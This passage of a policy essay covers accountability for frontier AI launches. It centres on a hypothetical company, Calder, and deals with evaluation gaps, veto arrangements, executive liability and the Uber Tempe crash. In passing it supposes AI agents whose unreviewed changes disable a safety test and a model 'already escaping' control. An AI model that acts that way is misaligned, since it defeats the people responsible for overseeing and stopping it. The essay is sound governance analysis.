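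The head of assurance sends the unfinished report to the head of product and the board, with a list of the four missing groups. The head of research has to explain how extra time affects the score, so she repeats 20 of the tasks with a ten-hour limit. The model succeeds at 13 of them, up from nine when it had an hour. By Wednesday the head of product knows that the report is incomplete, that the first score was too close to the threshold to be reassuring, and that the model may already be over it.

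He can wait for the report, release the model with the stronger safeguards, or go ahead on Friday as planned. Waiting five days at $3 million a day would cost $15 million. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the missing tests would reveal a serious danger, and a 5% chance that such a danger would lead to $10 billion of damage after release. The expected damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $25 million, so he should wait. If the first chance is only 2%, the expected damage falls to $10 million, which is less than the cost of waiting.

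Nobody knows whether the right figure is 5% or 2%, so a regulator could not fairly punish him just for choosing the wrong one. But it could punish him for ignoring the ten-hour results or for telling the board that the evaluator had found nothing. It could also hold him to Calder's threshold, which the company chose when it had no launch date to meet. If he cannot show that the model is below the threshold, the reasonable step is to apply the stronger safeguards or wait.

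### One owner, two owners or a separate power to stop

Calder gives one person the power to release a model and another the power to stop it. It could instead have left the decision to the head of product alone or made two people jointly responsible. Suppose that anyone in these posts would approve 10% of dangerous launches by mistake and block 10% of safe ones. If two people make their mistakes independently, the results are these:

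| Arrangement | Dangerous launches that go ahead | Safe launches that someone blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 10% | 10% |
| Joint owners, either of whom can release | 19% | 1% |
| Joint owners who must both agree | 1% | 19% |
| One person can release and another can stop | 1% | 19% |

Two owners can therefore be much better than one or nearly twice as bad, depending on what happens when they disagree. Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

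The bottom two arrangements give the same figures only because the example assumes independent judgement. Joint owners share a launch date and probably discuss it every day. If, half the time, one of them just agrees with the other, the share of dangerous launches that go ahead rises from 1% to 5.5%. Someone whose only power is to stop a launch has less reason to go along, provided that her pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. Giving the second person only that power also makes it easier to hold both people to account afterwards, because one approved the launch and the other did not stop it.

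This arrangement has two drawbacks. The first is that the head of product may become careless because he expects the head of assurance to catch his mistakes, much as people relied on QinetiQ to check the Nimrod's safety case. He should therefore have to record his decision and reasons before he hears hers. The second is that one safe launch in five meets an objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. At Calder the board would have that power, so a mistaken objection would usually delay a launch by five days rather than cancel it.

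The person who objects also needs protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare her to a worker on a Toyota production line, who can pull a cord to stop the factory without fear of punishment. They would count how many decisions changed after a challenge, but they would not treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either careful supervision or poor work earlier on.

### Objections and replies

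An executive could complain that, without a settled standard, a regulator will decide what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong. American senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), but that power alone would not define those steps. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues propose a standard of safety documentation based on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop negligence law case by case, partly by borrowing a product liability rule that lets a court infer a defect from how a product malfunctioned.

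Courts will be slow because they can act only after a harm and a lawsuit. A regulator could move faster by publishing examples of hard decisions, including ones like Calder's, and saying what it would have expected. Until then, it could judge executives by their company's published promises. This would tempt companies to promise less, so the law would have to set a minimum.

Founders pose a different problem, because they may be able to overrule or dismiss anyone below them. If Calder's founder orders a Friday launch, the head of product has a duty but lacks the authority to meet it. As in British military aviation, there should be a formal record whenever someone overrules the named person. The founder should have to sign it and answer for the decision, even if he holds no executive post. The regulator should also have to approve any dismissal of the head of assurance, so that the founder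 can't simply replace her with someone more compliant.

Fines may do little to deter people who own large stakes in their companies. Suppose an executive's shares are worth $2 billion and a launch will raise their value by 1%, or $20 million. If his salary is $1 million, a fine proportional to Abarca's would be about $105,000. With a one-in-ten chance of paying it, his expected loss is $10,500. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly expects corporate fines to be inconsequential for these companies and concludes that executives need personal liability too.

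Corporate penalties could be larger. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. Even the maximum daily fine would be less than five hours of OpenAI's revenue at its August rate. For individuals, the Australian approach of holding back pay would work better if it applied to shares. If the executive could not sell 40% of his stake for several years and would forfeit it after a serious failure, he would have $800 million at risk. A 2.5% chance of losing it would cancel his gain from the launch. A ban from the industry would also matter to someone who cares more about building AI than about money.

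Large penalties could make people secretive, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. At an AI company, the equivalent would be avoiding a test that might produce an alarming result, so the people who face the penalty should not choose the tests. A missing test should count against them more than a bad result they reported promptly. Engineers and evaluators who report problems need the same protection as mechanics and pilots, and the inquiry into causes has to stay separate from any case against an individual.

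The harm might also be so great that punishment afterwards would be pointless. A company can't fully pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, a problem lawyers call being judgment-proof. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly pay whatever the responsible company could not, so that each would have a reason to watch the others. This would improve compensation, but money could not undo a pandemic. Prison has a similar limit, since an executive can't serve more than a lifetime, however many people die.

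The law should punish dangerous conduct before it causes a catastrophe. The head of product should be liable if he hides an incomplete report, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Authorities also need to be able to intervene. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. But a court hearing would take far too long if a model were already escaping, so someone inside the company still has to be able to stop it.

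The hardest objection is that AI agents doing research themselves may work faster than anyone can supervise them. Suppose Calder's agents make 500 changes a day to its training software, and its engineers can carefully review only 60. After five working days, 2,200 changes have gone unchecked. If one of them disables a safety test, it would be absurd to say that the head of research should have spotted it.

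But she can answer for letting the backlog grow. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards of companies that use AI to improve AI already risk liability under Delaware's duty of oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each new generation of AI takes to build and how long an independent team takes to complete a review it defined in advance. They also suggest tracking "review debt", the unresolved findings a company carries from one stage into the next. Calder could make its agents stop at 1,000 unchecked changes until the engineers caught up. The agents would reach that limit on the third day and could then make only about 60 changes a day.

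That would be a large sacrifice, and the company would be tempted to use other AI systems as reviewers. This might be reasonable if they were reliable, but the head of research would then have to answer for trusting them. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a named person can't stop what she can't see, and that no record helps when a system acts faster than people can respond. In those conditions, the last decision a person controls may be whether to switch the agents on. That decision deserves at least as much scrutiny as a public release.

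### The person nearest the machine

A badly designed regime could leave a relatively powerless employee to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control.

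A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that her phone had distracted her. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had turned off the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

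In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job, but she had not written the software, set up the brakes or chosen to work alone. The Board also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager for its operations.

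Such gaps are easy to overlook in advance. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) compares the accident report with what a bow-tie, a standard method of safety analysis, would have identified. The bow-tie left out several of the roles and causes that mattered. The paper recommends that a safety case should state explicitly which people and organisations have duties that reduce each risk.

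If Uber had filed statements like Calder's, a named executive would have answered for the decision to put only one person in each car. That would not have excused the driver, but prosecutors could also have questioned the executive about the conditions she worked in. At an AI company, the equivalent of the safety driver might be an engineer on a night shift who has half an hour to decide whether an alarm is real, or a contractor who set up a test environment from unclear instructions. A regulator should name the executive who decides how many engineers work that shift and could have paid for a second one, and should not accept the engineer or the contractor as the named person for safety.
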